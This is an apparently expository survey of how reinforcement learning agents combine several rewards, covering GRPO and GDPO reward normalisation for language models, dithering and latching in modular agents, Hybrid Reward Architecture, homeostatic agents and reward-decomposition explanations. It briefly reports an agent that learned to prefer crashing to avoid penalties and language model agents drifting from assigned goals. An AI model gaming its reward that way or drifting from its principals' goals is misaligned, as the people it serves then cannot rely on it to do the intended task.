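Companies that train language models by reinforcement learning also combine several rewards, such as one for correct answers and one for short answers. There is usually only one learner, but its training signal still depends on how the rewards are scaled relative to each other. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of responses to each question, and the rewards for each response are added up. GRPO then subtracts the group's average total from each response's total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response.

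*Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, explains that high-variance rewards can dominate when rewards are added before they are normalised. Suppose one response earns 10 for style and 0 for correctness, and another earns 0 for style and 1 for correctness. GRPO favours the first because its total is 10, compared with 1 for the second. If the style reward ran from 0 to 1 instead, the two responses would tie.

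In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) normalise each reward separately within the group before adding them. They also show that GRPO loses information even when all rewards have the same scale. For example, two responses might be scored on two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one response earns neither reward, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. A final normalisation over the whole batch of questions keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards.

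The researchers trained three small language models on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the results were:

| Model | Correct: before, GRPO, GDPO | Too long: before, GRPO, GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 23.1%, 29.4% | 91.5%, 10.8%, 6.5% |
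| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 50.2%, 53.1% | 85.6%, 2.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 54.6%, 56.9% | 71.3%, 2.5%, 0.1% |

GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons across these models and five sets of problems. It was more accurate in ten and less accurate in four. But on AIME, all three models solved fewer problems after training with either method than before. Both methods made answers much shorter but lost some correct ones in doing so.

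GDPO also helped when the rewards had different ranges. In a task that required models to call software tools, the reward for correct calls ran from −3 to 3 and the reward for the right format from 0 to 1. Averaged over five runs, the smaller model's accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and its rate of correctly formatted answers was 80.7%, compared with 76.3%.

Normalising each reward separately has the weakness that Humphrys noticed with two actions. In a group of two responses, the one that scores higher on a reward gets an advantage of 0.71 for it, whether it leads by 6 points or by 0.1. Rewards that can only be 0 or 1 avoid this problem, and larger groups reduce it.

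With all rewards on one scale, the designer can set priorities through weights, which GDPO applies after normalising. But lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7B model exceeded the length limit on AIME, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. According to Liu and colleagues, this is because a model can learn to write shorter answers much faster than it can learn to solve harder problems, so it optimises for the easier reward even at a reduced weight.

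Control improved when the model received the length reward only for answers that were also correct. With this rule, GDPO brought the 7B model to 57.7% on AIME, above its accuracy before training, and 12.3% of its answers were too long. GRPO with the same rule reached 53.3%, with 29.2% too long. Lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the number of overlong answers.

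## Whether the agent finishes what it starts

Well-chosen reward scales can give the right module control at one step, but the arbiter chooses again at the next step and may pick another module. An agent dithers when it switches between goals so often that it finishes none of them. It keeps spending effort to start on a goal, then leaves before it has gained enough to make up for that effort. Switching can also be useful. A house robot does well to pick up dirt on its way to the plug, and it should abandon the dirt when a fire breaks out.

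In *Flexible latching*, Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010) measure dithering by comparing two kinds of action. Eating is a primary action because it satisfies hunger, while finding food and walking to it are secondary actions. The more an agent dithers, the more secondary actions it carries out for each primary one.

### Food in the north and water in the south

The standard example, from the section *Cross-Exclusion* in Minsky's *Society of Mind*, is an animal that is very hungry and very thirsty, with food to the north and a lake to the south. Its strongest need always controls its body. The animal walks north because it is slightly more hungry than thirsty, but after one bite thirst is the stronger need, so it sets off for the lake. One sip makes hunger the stronger need again. The animal keeps walking back and forth while both needs grow.

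Suppose that food and water are ten steps apart, and that hunger and thirst each rise by 1 per step. A mouthful takes one step and lowers the need it serves by 5. If the animal starts at the food with hunger at 31 and thirst at 30, one bite leaves them at 27 and 31. It reaches the water with hunger at 37 and thirst at 41, and one sip leaves them at 38 and 37. When it gets back to the food, they are at 48 and 47, so both needs have risen by 17 in 22 steps.

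With k mouthfuls at each end, a round trip lasts 20 + 2k steps. Each need rises by that amount and falls by 5k:

| Mouthfuls at each end | Steps in a round trip | Removed from each need | Net change in each need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 5 | +17 |
| 3 | 26 | 15 | +11 |
| 6 | 32 | 30 | +2 |
| 7 | 34 | 35 | −1 |
| 10 | 40 | 50 | −10 |

An animal that always leaves after fewer than seven mouthfuls eventually starves. If food and water are d steps apart, it needs at least 2d/3 mouthfuls per visit. If they are one step apart, one mouthful is enough, and Minsky points out that constant switching would do no harm at a dinner table. How long an agent should persist therefore depends on how much it loses by switching.

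### Persistence from discounting alone

Humphrys replies that an agent can avoid this trap without any special mechanism. He agrees with Sahota, another researcher on action selection, that the animal goes wrong by acting only on how urgent its needs are and ignoring how near each goal is.

A module's Q-values already reflect distance. Suppose food worth 1 is within reach, and another module gets its way for one step. The food module can still collect the food one step later, when it is worth γ, so it stands to lose 1 − γ. If the food is one step further off, the same delay costs γ − γ² = γ(1 − γ). These losses are the modules' W-values, so a module competes harder as it approaches its goal:

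| Discount factor | Loss with goal in reach | Loss one step further off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

Humphrys used 0.6 in his experiments, which leaves a comfortable margin for error. At 0.9, an error of just over 0.01 in one module's estimate can reverse the result, and at 0.99 almost any error can.

Changing needs can also reverse it. Humphrys expects a slightly hungry animal to keep eating even if it is very thirsty, as long as no water is in sight. He says this follows from how W-values work, but it also depends on how the rewards change with need. Suppose a bite is worth 0.8 to a slightly hungry animal and a drink is worth 1 to a very thirsty one. With γ at 0.9 and the water one step further away than the food, the food module stands to lose 0.08 and the water module 0.09, so the animal leaves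 the food for the water.

The margin is much wider when the other goal is far away, which is also when switching takes the most time. A goal n steps further away has a loss of γⁿ(1 − γ). In Minsky's example, with γ at 0.9, the water module loses 0.035 for each unit of reward if the animal takes another bite. The food module loses 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 if the animal walks away, because it takes one step to leave and another to come back.

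Suppose each mouthful is worth as much as the animal's current need, and both needs start at 40 while the animal is at the food. After seven mouthfuls, hunger is 12 and thirst is 47. The food module would lose 0.19 × 12 = 2.28 and the water module 0.035 × 47 = 1.64, so the animal keeps eating. After the eighth mouthful, the losses are 1.52 and 1.67, so it leaves. It then drinks 14 mouthfuls at the lake before turning back, so it survives comfortably.

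The animal also doesn't turn back halfway. Each step south increases what the water module would lose by going back and reduces what the food module would lose by going on. In *Further work*, Humphrys describes this as positive feedback that enforces persistence. If modules have almost nothing in common, he expects the one that starts first to keep control until it finishes, and then another to take its turn.

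Discounting can prevent dithering in Minsky's case, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. With γ at 0.99, the losses are only 1% or 2% of the values they are calculated from, so small errors in those values can still cause needless switches. A low discount factor protects against such errors, but at 0.6 a drink ten steps away counts for so little that the animal would keep eating until its hunger was almost gone, however thirsty it became.

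### Humphrys's ranking of the rules

Humphrys ranked the arbiters by how single-minded they are. He put the highest-value rule at one end and compared it to a one-track mind, because it follows one module and ignores the rest. He put greatest mass at the other end, because he expected an agent using it to dither. He warned that a rule favoring actions most modules rate fairly well may keep choosing compromises, so that the agent completes nothing. He placed W-learning in between, because one module is usually in control but others can correct it when they rate its choice much worse than their own.

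He argued for this ranking but never measured it. He did not test greatest mass, and he scored the house robot on points rather than on switches or finished tasks. In *Further work*, he suggested that a better test would also penalise agents for ignoring a goal.

Minsky's example doesn't support the ranking. When two modules each propose one action and the agent must take one of the two, negotiated W-learning and greatest mass always choose the same action, because the modules' summed value is higher for the first module's action exactly when that module would lose more than the other if overruled. So both rules make the animal leave after eight mouthfuls. The highest-value rule makes it leave after six, because it compares a bite worth 16 with a distant drink worth 0.349 × 46 = 16.04. It leaves out the extra step needed to come back, so here it is the least persistent of the three. The rules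 can differ in other ways when there are more modules or a compromise action is available, so their ranking depends on the task.

An agent that uses greatest mass with egocentric values can also get stuck at an attractor and finish nothing, but it freezes or circles in one place instead of abandoning one goal for another.

### Timers, fatigue and bonuses

A designer can force an agent to persist by making the arbiter choose less often. Minsky considers this remedy but points out that it makes the animal worse at handling emergencies. In the example, the arbiter could choose once every 17 steps, which allows ten for walking and seven for eating. That would keep the animal alive, but it might ignore a predator for 16 steps. If the lake were 20 steps away, the interval would have to be 34 steps.

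Some models of animal behaviour use fatigue to stop one drive from keeping control indefinitely: the longer an activity has lasted, the more likely the animal is to switch. In a related model by the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, pressure builds up in a neglected drive until the animal performs the behaviour even where it serves no purpose. Humphrys agrees with Tyrrell that this is a flaw in any method of action selection, and argues that control should change only for a reason present in the current state. He proposes including internal conditions such as hunger and dirtiness in the state, so that a weak cleaning module may win only when the animal is very dirty and not hungry. The animal still alternates between activities, but a designer can find out why it switched.

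Another remedy is to give the current goal a fixed bonus. Suppose the animal follows its strongest need but leaves the food only when thirst exceeds hunger by more than the bonus. Each mouthful shifts the balance by 5 points, since hunger falls by 4 and thirst rises by 1. With a bonus of 12, the animal settles into taking six mouthfuls per visit, which is one too few. A bonus of 15 always keeps it there for at least seven. If the lake were 20 steps away, the animal would need a bonus of about 33, so a designer has to know how long switching takes before choosing the bonus.

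A bonus that is too large keeps an agent on a goal it should abandon. People show a similar bias. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, had people choose repeatedly between goals that gave a reward only when complete. People gave too much weight to the progress they had made and too little to their chances of success. A model in which progress builds up "momentum" for a goal explained their choices better than the alternatives.

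### Drives that inhibit each other

Minsky's other suggestion is cross-exclusion, in which each drive sends signals that weaken its rivals. A small lead grows quickly because a weakened drive is less able to inhibit the leader. The winner then stays in control until a strong outside influence changes the balance.

Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015), in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, tested the idea with a simulated animal that travels between food and water. Their model distinguishes a deficit, x, which is how much the body lacks, from a motivation, v, which controls behaviour. The animal always follows its higher motivation. With the constants renamed, the motivation for food changes at the rate

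a × (rate of change of x₁) + b(x₁ − v₁) − mv₂

where x₁ is the food deficit, v₁ the motivation for food and v₂ the motivation for water. If a is less than 1, eating initially reduces the motivation by less than it reduces the deficit, which acts like a bonus for continuing. The second term pulls the motivation back towards the deficit, at a speed set by b. The last term is inhibition by the other drive, with strength m.

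The researchers interrupted the animal at random times and gave it a penalty of x₁² + x₂², which counts one large deficit as worse than two moderate ones with the same total. They varied both the travel time and the rate of interruptions over a tenfold range. In every combination, the best settings included inhibition that was stronger than the pull back towards the deficit (m > b). With inhibition this strong, one motivation tends to become high and the other low, so the animal switches less often.

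The animal didn't need finely tuned settings. Every setting with positive feedback and m > b had a penalty within 3% of the best one found, while the gap between the best and worst settings averaged more than 12%. The 12% figure covers all the settings tried, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of inhibition. The simulated deficits also didn't grow while the animal neglected them, so the experiment can't show whether inhibition would save Minsky's animal from starving.

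Real animals do take travel into account. Marshall and colleagues cite experiments on several species in which animals stayed longer at each food source and switched less often when the sources were further apart.

### Latching until a need is satisfied

A latch keeps a drive in control after the need that triggered it has become less urgent. The simplest version uses two thresholds, like a thermostat. For example, an animal might start eating when its energy falls below 200 and stop only when it reaches 300. Without the second threshold, it would stop eating just above 200 and soon have to start again.

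A strict latch can waste time when something interrupts the agent. Rohlfshagen and Bryson give the example of an animal that has almost finished grooming when its partner leaves. With a strict latch, the animal may spend five minutes searching for a new partner to get five more seconds of grooming. Their flexible latch adds a third threshold between the other two. If the agent is interrupted when the need is above this level, it treats the drive as satisfied and reconsiders its priorities.

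One simulation had five agents with four activities. Eating and drinking came first, then grooming, then exploring. The energy for each need fell by 0.1 per step, and a primary action restored 1.1. All three kinds of agent began to serve a need when its energy fell below 200. Food and water were as far apart as possible, and after an interruption the agent could not stay at the same source. Over 5,000 steps, an agent without latches carried out only 886 primary actions and never groomed or explored. A latch of 10 units raised the total only to 903, but latches of 50 and 100 units raised it to 2,824 and 3,498.

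With latches of 100 units, interruptions had these effects:

| Interruptions during each activity | Primary actions, strict latch | Primary actions, flexible latch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,498 | 3,498 |
| 1 | 2,627 | 3,195 |
| 3 | 1,493 | 2,906 |
| 5 | 1,028 | 2,666 |

With five interruptions, agents with strict latches almost never groomed or explored, while those with flexible latches groomed 474 times and explored 1,222 times. The best setting put the third threshold at the same level as the first, so that an interrupted agent reconsiders immediately if its need is no longer below the trigger level.

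Each interruption forced the agent to leave its source, which made continuing with the same need inefficient and so favoured the flexible latch. But the flexible latch also did better in a less artificial world, where food and water appeared at random places and ran out. With latches of 100 units, agents carried out 2,697 primary actions if the latches were flexible and 2,131 if they were strict. With latches of 10 units, flexibility made no significant difference.

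A latch can also be dangerous if it keeps an agent on one need while another becomes critical. In a harsher version with a lower trigger level, Rohlfshagen and Bryson let eating and drinking interrupt each other when either need became critical. Their measure of deaths fell from 861 to 417 with two interruptions per activity and from 1,143 to 472 with three, but rose from 0 to 60 with one. Their agents followed hand-written plans and learned nothing, so the experiments show what a latch can add to fixed priorities but not whether learned Q-values need one.

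### Switching costs in learned agents

Hierarchical reinforcement learning has a similar problem with options, which are skills that each have their own policy and stopping rule. When an option stops, a higher-level policy chooses the next one. Agents that learn these stopping rules often end options at nearly every step.

In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) penalize the agent by a fixed amount, η, for stopping an option. Training then makes an option more likely to stop only where its value is lower than the value of choosing again by more than η, rather than by any amount. They interpret η as a margin for errors or uncertainty in the estimated values.

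A fixed cost has the same weakness as a fixed bonus, because the right size depends on the values in the task. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, train the cost to match how much better the current option is than the best alternative. If the current option is worth 10 and the best alternative 7, the target cost is 3. If an alternative is worth 12, the target is zero. They compared this value-gap cost with no cost, a fixed cost, and a cost that shrinks the longer an option lasts. After training in a four-room maze, all the agents reached the goal every time, with these averages over ten runs:

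| Cost of stopping | Steps to the goal | Switches to a different option | Steps per option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Fixed at 0.005 | 33.0 | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 30.2 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Based on duration | 68.7 | 1.0 | 27.3 |
| Based on the value gap | 19.1 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The agent that switched least took by far the longest route, so a low switch count is not a good measure of success. The value-gap cost also helped when the researchers moved the goal in a game about steering a ball around obstacles. In the first ten attempts after the move, the agent with this cost succeeded 52% of the time, against 18% with the fixed cost and 15% with the duration-based cost. Results varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 27 to 38 percentage points), and every agent in this comparison eventually recovered. All the options served a single reward, so these tests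 concern switching between skills rather than between modules with separate goals.

Language model agents have a different problem with switching goals. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent with a main goal, such as reducing emissions, must first pursue a temporary one, such as profit, and then return to the main goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports a similar test in which newer models consistently identified the new goal when the first phase ended, but most still didn't follow it perfectly. These goals come from written instructions, not from modules with their own rewards, so it isn't clear that a better arbiter would help.

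### When a sum needs no remedy

Greatest mass needs no timer, bonus or latch if its modules meet the conditions for an exact sum and have learned the values of the best policy. The sum then equals the Q-value of a monolithic agent, which already accounts for the time spent walking and how much both needs grow on the way. The agent leaves the food when setting off for the lake is worth more than another bite, and a bonus could only make it leave too late. Harb and colleagues note that an agent with no switching cost can still have an optimal policy. Even constant alternation can be right when there is no switching cost. Marshall and colleagues point out that always serving the strongest need is then provably optimal in their model.

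Minsky's animal could meet these conditions with a penalty at each step equal to the sum of its squared needs, with the hunger term going to a food module and the thirst term to a water module. Both modules would need the same discount factor, high enough to give the next visit proper weight. The food module would also have to observe thirst, because thirst affects when the animal will leave the food. If each need ranges from 0 to 60 and there are 11 positions, each module needs 61 × 61 × 11 = 40,931 states. A food module that observes only hunger and position needs 671, but its values can't account for when thirst will make the animal leave. An agent with such modules may therefore still benefit from a latch or a switching cost.

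## Whether splitting by goal improves learning

A designer can leave thirst out of the food module's input, which makes its table about 60 times smaller but introduces some errors in its values. The usual alternative is to train one large network on the total reward, so that it learns which parts of the input matter.

### Small modules or one large network

Modules make it easy to reuse what the agent has learned. In the model in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, all objects of the same kind share one value function. An agent that has learned to avoid one obstacle can handle ten by looking up each obstacle's position relative to the agent in the same table and adding the results. A single network has to learn from experience that obstacles are similar.

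On the other hand, a single network can learn how goals interact, for example that one route passes both the food and the water. Designers also don't have to divide the reward or choose inputs for each module, which removes a source of error. What the network learns for one goal can also help with another, since a wall can block the way to both food and water.

Experiments that compare modular and monolithic agents are hard to interpret, because modular agents usually receive more information. If a monolithic agent receives a total reward of 0, the reward doesn't show whether nothing happened or a gain of 10 cancelled a loss of 10. A modular agent receives the gain and the loss separately. If it learns faster, the extra information may be the reason.

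### One head per reward

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes HRA, an architecture whose modules are parts of one network. Each reward has its own head, which outputs a value for every action. The heads share the layers below them, called the trunk, and a final layer combines their values by greatest mass.

An ordinary deep Q-network can have exactly the same layers and connections, but training corrects different numbers. If Qₖ(s,a) is the value from head k and yₖ is its target, HRA reduces

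Σₖ (yₖ − Qₖ(s,a))²

The deep Q-network has a single target, y, for the total, and reduces

(y − Σₖ Qₖ(s,a))²

Suppose two heads output 3 and 7, and the correct value for each is 5. The deep Q-network's total is already right, so training changes nothing, whereas HRA moves both heads towards 5.

The heads can learn egocentric or agnostic values, so their sum is usually not the true value of the best policy. Van Seijen and colleagues accept this because very different values can lead to the same choices. They look for values that are easy to learn and still rank a good action first.

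A test of this idea used a 10-by-10 grid with ten possible fruit locations. Each episode starts with fruit at five of them, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each piece it eats. It has to eat all five as quickly as possible, within 300 steps. An agent with a single module for all the fruit must distinguish up to 63,800 states, because each of the 100 positions can occur with any of 638 sets of remaining fruit. A module for one piece of fruit needs to distinguish only the 100 positions.

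HRA had ten heads, one per location, and clearly outperformed a deep Q-network with the same structure. Both learned from steps generated by a random policy, so better exploration can't explain the difference. HRA did best with agnostic values, while the deep Q-network did best with ordinary Q-learning.

The researchers then gave HRA more knowledge. First, they connected each head only to the agent's position and its own fruit. They then specified that a head's value is zero once its fruit is gone, which reduced each head to a small table. Finally, they let the agent learn the way to every location, whether or not that location held fruit. These additions brought further large improvements.

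The deep Q-network performed worse when given the structure from the first stage. This is probably because the best route depends on which combination of fruit remains, and a sum of heads that each observe one piece can't represent that. HRA isn't trained to represent this dependence, so the restriction only removes irrelevant input. Dividing the network therefore helped only when the learning targets were divided in the same way.

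### Ms. Pac-Man

For the game Ms. Pac-Man, van Seijen and colleagues replaced the network with tables. Each table holds the values of reaching one location in the maze, assuming random movement. To value a pellet, the agent multiplies the table for the pellet's location by 10, the number of points a pellet earns. For a ghost, it multiplies the table for the ghost's current location by −1,000. The agent switches tables as a ghost moves, so it never has to learn about each ghost separately.

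The researchers compared HRA with A3C, a standard method that trains a single network. One version of A3C received the screen's pixels and another received the positions of the objects. The scores were:

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier method | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| A3C with pixels | 2,168 | 626 |

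Random starts are harder because the agent begins at various points taken from a human's game. HRA needed less training than A3C, about 150 million frames compared with 800 million.

HRA relied on a lot of knowledge supplied by hand. The researchers extracted every object's position from the screen, divided the points by object and added a penalty for touching a ghost. They also built in the assumption that an object's value depends on reaching its location. This assumption shrinks the problem from about 10⁷⁷ possible states in the full input to about 950 in each table. With four maps, about 400 locations per map and nine actions, the tables hold about 14 million numbers.

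A3C scored low even when it was given object positions, so this part of the knowledge was not enough by itself. But that result doesn't separate the effect of dividing the reward from the effects of the tables, the weights and the other differences. The single networks in the comparison also date from 2017 or earlier, so the scores don't show what a large network can do now.

One of the two problems with simply adding the values was that the agent kept repeating the same bad path. The researchers added one head that outputs random values for the first 50 steps of a game and another that favours actions the agent has rarely tried. HRA performed very poorly when it had neither head.

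The second problem appeared when the agent reached about 10,000 points and its scores began to fall. With only a few pellets left, the ghosts' values outweighed those of the pellets, and the agent was too cautious to finish a level. It became more cautious as it learned more about the ghosts. Van Seijen and colleagues solved this by rescaling the summed values of everything that earns points to a range of 0 to 1 and setting the ghost weight to −10. This kept the influence of the last pellets strong, but a person had to set one more priority.

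HRA also reached 999,990 points, the highest score the game can display, in under 3,000 games. For this result, an extra head memorised the moves that had completed a level without losing a life and repeated them when that level came up again. This works only because the game starts the same way every time, so the score is not evidence that splitting by goal improves learning.

### Agents with several bodily needs

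HRA needed special heads to explore, but other experiments suggest that competing modules can explore without help. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) simulated an agent with four bodily needs. Homeostasis means keeping internal conditions, such as energy and water, near a desired level.

The agent lives on a grid with a different resource concentrated around each corner. It observes its four internal levels and the amounts of all four resources in the 3-by-3 square around it. Each level starts at 0.5 and has a target of 5. It falls by 0.004 per step and rises by the amount of the matching resource at the agent's new location. The resources never run out, but staying in one corner lets the other three levels fall. The agent has a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

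The modular agent had one deep Q-network for each need and chose actions by greatest mass. The monolithic agent had a single deep Q-network with as many adjustable weights as all the modules combined, about 1.09 million. Every module received the same input as the monolithic agent, so smaller states can't explain any advantage the modular agent had. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.5, which the researchers chose because it worked best for the monolithic agent.

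Both agents began with random actions and gradually reduced them to 1% of steps. The researchers varied the length of this phase from 1 to 10,000 steps. The monolithic agent improved with longer exploration. The modular agent performed about equally well at every length, and with almost no initial exploration it matched or beat the best monolithic agents. It also stabilised its levels sooner, while the monolithic agent overshot at first.

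Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one module exploits what it has learned, the others explore. If the food module takes the agent to the food corner, the water module learns from every step of a route it would not have chosen, and may find water along the way. When food becomes less urgent, another module gains influence and leads the agent elsewhere. This explanation depends on control passing between modules, which happens easily when needs grow over time. In Ms. Pac-Man, nothing similar forced the agent off its usual path, which may be why HRA needed the extra heads.

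To test robustness, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20 halfway through each agent's life, a higher value than either agent had encountered before. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, but the monolithic agent's were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover.

The reward formulas may explain much of this difference. If dᵢ is the distance between need i and its desired level, the agents receive a reward equal to the fall in these quantities:

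| Agent | Quantity to reduce |
|---|---|
| Module i | dᵢ² |
| Monolithic agent | √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴) |

Suppose the agent brings its food level from 4 points below the desired level to 3 points below. The food module always receives 16 − 9 = 7. The monolithic agent also receives 7 if its other needs are satisfied. But once another level is stuck at 20, which is 15 too high, it receives only

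√(15⁴ + 4⁴) − √(15⁴ + 3⁴) = 225.57 − 225.18 = 0.39

So its reward for the same improvement is about 18 times smaller. A monolithic agent whose reward was the sum of the modules' rewards would still have received 7. The experiment did not include such an agent, so it can't show that the modules caused the difference in performance.

The group's journal paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to various environments. Modular agents again explored without external pressure and coped with changing environments. They still controlled their internal levels well as the number of needs increased. The paper attributes the last two results to exploration and to more efficient internal representations. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, also interprets the work as a sign that modules improve efficiency in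 complex environments.

### Separate estimates for the same policy

Experiments by MacGlashan and colleagues at Sony isolate the effect of separate heads more cleanly. Their agent, SAC-D, extends soft actor-critic (SAC) by giving the critic, which estimates values, one head per reward. All heads learn the values of the actor's current policy, so their weighted sum estimates the same quantity as the ordinary critic. The agent's goal and the total reward it receives are defined the same way as in ordinary SAC.

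The simplest version did significantly worse than ordinary SAC, and MacGlashan and colleagues found two causes. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate because learned values tend to be too high. One cause was applying this rule to each head separately, which makes the total too low. If one critic's heads output 5 and 2 and the other's output 3 and 4, both totals are 7, but taking the lower value for each reward gives 3 + 2 = 5. SAC-D instead uses all the values from the critic with the lower total.

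The other cause was conflict between the heads during training, because a correction that helps one head can harm another. The researchers addressed this with CAGrad, which adjusts each training step to improve the worst-performing head as much as possible. Across eight simulated control tasks, the version with both changes scored slightly higher than SAC overall, though its results varied more. It was significantly better than SAC at making a two-legged robot cross difficult terrain. Without CAGrad, SAC-D did worse than all the other methods at controlling the four-legged Ant robot.

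SAC-D received the separate rewards while SAC received only their total, so the small overall difference between them suggests that seeing the separate rewards doesn't usually speed up learning much. HRA's larger gains probably come more from easier targets and knowledge about the task. Van Seijen and colleagues also note that UNREAL, which trains a network on additional prediction tasks to improve its internal features, had brought only minimal gains on Atari games.

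A fuller test would compare three agents on the same task. The first would learn only from the total reward. The second would also predict each reward separately but choose actions by a single total value. The third would choose actions by adding up the values of separate modules. Comparing the first two would measure the benefit of learning from the separate rewards, and comparing the last two would measure the benefit of the modules.

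### What a shared trunk keeps separate

Heads on a shared trunk are only partly separate. Each has its own target and its own final weights, so a wrong prediction about fuel doesn't enter the target for landing. But all heads use the trunk's features, and every head's errors change those features, so training on one reward can alter the values for another even if the second reward hasn't changed. HRA's tables for Ms. Pac-Man avoid this because changing one table doesn't affect the others.

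Separate heads can reduce interference between rewards. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compares two critics for training an image generator on three rewards. Both critics had the same trunk, but one had a small head for each reward and the other had a single head for all three. Separate heads gave better results on every reward.

Rewards can still conflict in the actor even when their critics are completely separate, because every reward trains the same policy. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) describes one remedy, which calculates a separate correction for each reward and ranks the rewards by priority. If two corrections conflict, the method removes the part of the lower-priority one that opposes the other. Suppose a policy has two adjustable weights. The higher-priority reward would change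 them by (3, 1) and the lower-priority one by (−2, 2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives −6 + 2 = −4, and the negative sign indicates a conflict. The method changes the second correction to (−0.8, 2.4), for which the same calculation gives zero.

Designers can also use separate critics to balance rewards that arrive at different rates. In *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025), a legged robot with an arm has one critic for walking, one for the arm and one for the timing of its footsteps. Rewards for footstep timing are comparatively rare. The method normalises the critics' signals before adding them, so the rarer rewards still affect the policy.

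Normalising rewards separately changes what the agent optimises. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) finds that, in GRPO, the method for training language models described earlier, little is lost when the rewards are nearly independent. Rewards for format and accuracy are an example, since a well-formatted answer may be right or wrong.

### Explaining a choice by its rewards

Juozapaitis and colleagues explain why an agent prefers one action to another by subtracting the values for each reward. In the three-module example, greatest mass prefers action 3 to action 1:

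| | Module A | Module B | Module C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 3 | 1 | 9 | 19 | 29 |
| Action 1 | 10 | 1 | 17 | 28 |
| Difference | −9 | +8 | +2 | +1 |

With many rewards, the full list of differences is hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the only disadvantage is A's loss of 9. B's gain of 8 doesn't outweigh it, so the explanation needs both B and C. When the agent prefers action 3 to action 4, the differences are +1 for A, +7 for B and −1 for C. B's gain alone outweighs C's loss, so the explanation can leave out A.

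The researchers applied this to agents that had learned to land the spacecraft in Lunar Lander. Near the landing pad, the agents' choices depended almost entirely on extra rewards that the game's designers had added to guide learning, such as those for low speed and closeness to the pad. The researchers had expected avoiding a crash to matter most there. An agent that used HRA's learning rule preferred to crash, because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability.

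The separate values also revealed errors that a total would have hidden. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that HRA's learning rule produced large positive predictions for some rewards that could only be penalties. Early training had produced small positive values, which later updates amplified. MacGlashan and colleagues found that SAC-D's prediction for crashing also drifted above zero. Forcing it to stay negative made the predictions easier to interpret but didn't change how well the agent learned to land.

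A reward can have a large value without affecting the agent's choices. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a reward's influence by how much the next adjustment to the chosen action would change without that reward. In the two-legged robot, the penalty for falling had the most influence early in training. The robot had learned to stand still because random movements usually ended in a fall. Starting the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raising it to 1 during training helped the robot make progress sooner.

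These values describe only the agent's current policy. A designer who halves the penalty for falling can use them to calculate how the current policy would score under the new weights, but not to predict how the robot will behave after it learns a new policy.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, also used separate heads to train real robot arms, with one head for completing the task and another for grasping. They argue that distant rewards are hard for a single critic to predict from noisy camera images, and that each head has a simpler prediction to learn. Success rates rose from 60% with a leading existing method to 80% with theirs for picking up and placing a tennis ball, from 60% to 90% for a banana, and from 25% to 95% for moving a simulated block. The arm also learned to put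 a pot back in place, a task at which the existing method consistently failed.

Other changes may account for part of these gains. The new method rewards grasping at every step, based on the gripper's width or force, but gives the task reward only on success. It also trains the arm and the gripper with a shared critic, so each can adapt to the other.

Another line of work splits rewards by sign, with one learner for gains and one for losses. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such method, MaxPain, in which the learner for losses uses the lowest value in the next state instead of the highest. If the two possible next actions are worth −10 and 0 to this learner, it uses −10, whereas a head in HRA with egocentric values would use 0. Predictions of danger therefore spread more sharply to earlier states. The agent may then underestimate its total value,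 because it will usually avoid the worst action.

Modules seem to make some robot swarms less sensitive to the choice of reward. The experiments in *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) first rewarded each robot in a way that matched the swarm's goal, and then only for its own results. After the change, the modular learner performed about as well as before, while the non-modular one did much worse. The researchers don't yet have an explanation.

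*Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (Staples, 2026) describes an architecture that copies the division of labour in insect brains. It has separate parts for the senses, the direction of travel and memory. Four small controllers propose movements to stabilise, avoid, approach or explore, and a learned arbiter blends their proposals. All parts learn from one total reward, so the architecture is split by function rather than by goal.

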